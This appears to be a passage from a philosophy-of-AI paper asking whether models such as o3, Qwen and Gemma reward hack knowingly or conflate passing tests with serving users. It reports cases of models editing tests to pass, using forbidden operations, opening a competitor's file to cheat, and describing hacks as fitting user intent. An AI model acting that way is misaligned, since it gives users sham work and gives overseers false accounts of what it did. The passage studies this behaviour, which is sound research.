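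The directions in *From Rebound to Remedy* do well on accuracy, since they sorted every test sentence correctly, but this doesn't show that the models use them when they hack. The task badness direction in Qwen meets the standard of use, and to some extent uniformity, because it was taken from stories about everyday tasks and also affects programming. However, it represents how well a task is going. To pursue a proxy knowingly, a model must represent the difference between passing the tests and doing what the user asked.

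The standard of use is awkward to apply to a system that knowingly pursues a proxy. The knowing tutor chooses lessons for the marks they produce, so changing its forecast of learning would not change its choice. An experimenter who looked only at its choices would conclude that it doesn't use the forecast and therefore doesn't represent learning. She would have to look for the forecast's effect elsewhere, such as in what the tutor tells a parent about a pupil's progress. With a language model, she could alter a state that seems to represent the user's wishes and check whether this affects how the model describes its work, as well as whether it hacks.

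For Unnsteinsson, a thinker has a belief if attributing it best explains what the thinker does. By that standard, the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face believed the attack was not part of its task. The case is less clear for o3, because a habit of hacking and an ability to judge plans when asked would together explain its hacks and its answers.

### Results that fit conflation better

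The tasks on which o3 reliably said that its hacks fitted the user's intentions are the most obvious candidates for conflation. If o3 had a single representation for a high score and a satisfied user, it would give this answer sincerely. But it could also have represented the two separately and been wrong about what the user would accept. METR suggests that models may see some tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. A model with that view would misjudge what the user wanted without conflating it with a high score.

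Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found a similar case with Gemma. They gave it business assignments in which its work was repeatedly rejected, and a competitor's finished work was in a file it could access. In most of the runs where Gemma cheated, it opened the file after at most one rejection, and its reasoning showed no clear sign that it considered this wrong. The instructions didn't make clear whether it was allowed to open the file, so it may have read them differently from the researchers.

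In another of METR's tasks, models were allowed to use only a small set of operations, but they often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether the models had learned to break rules for a higher score or had forgotten the instructions. If they had forgotten, this would be a case of neglect, because the model would have no active representation of the rule to confuse with anything.

If a model believed that passing the tests and having a correct program were the same thing, it should become more confident in its program after editing a test to make it pass. METR asked o3 what the user intended, not whether the program works, so the answer can't show whether o3's confidence rose in this way.
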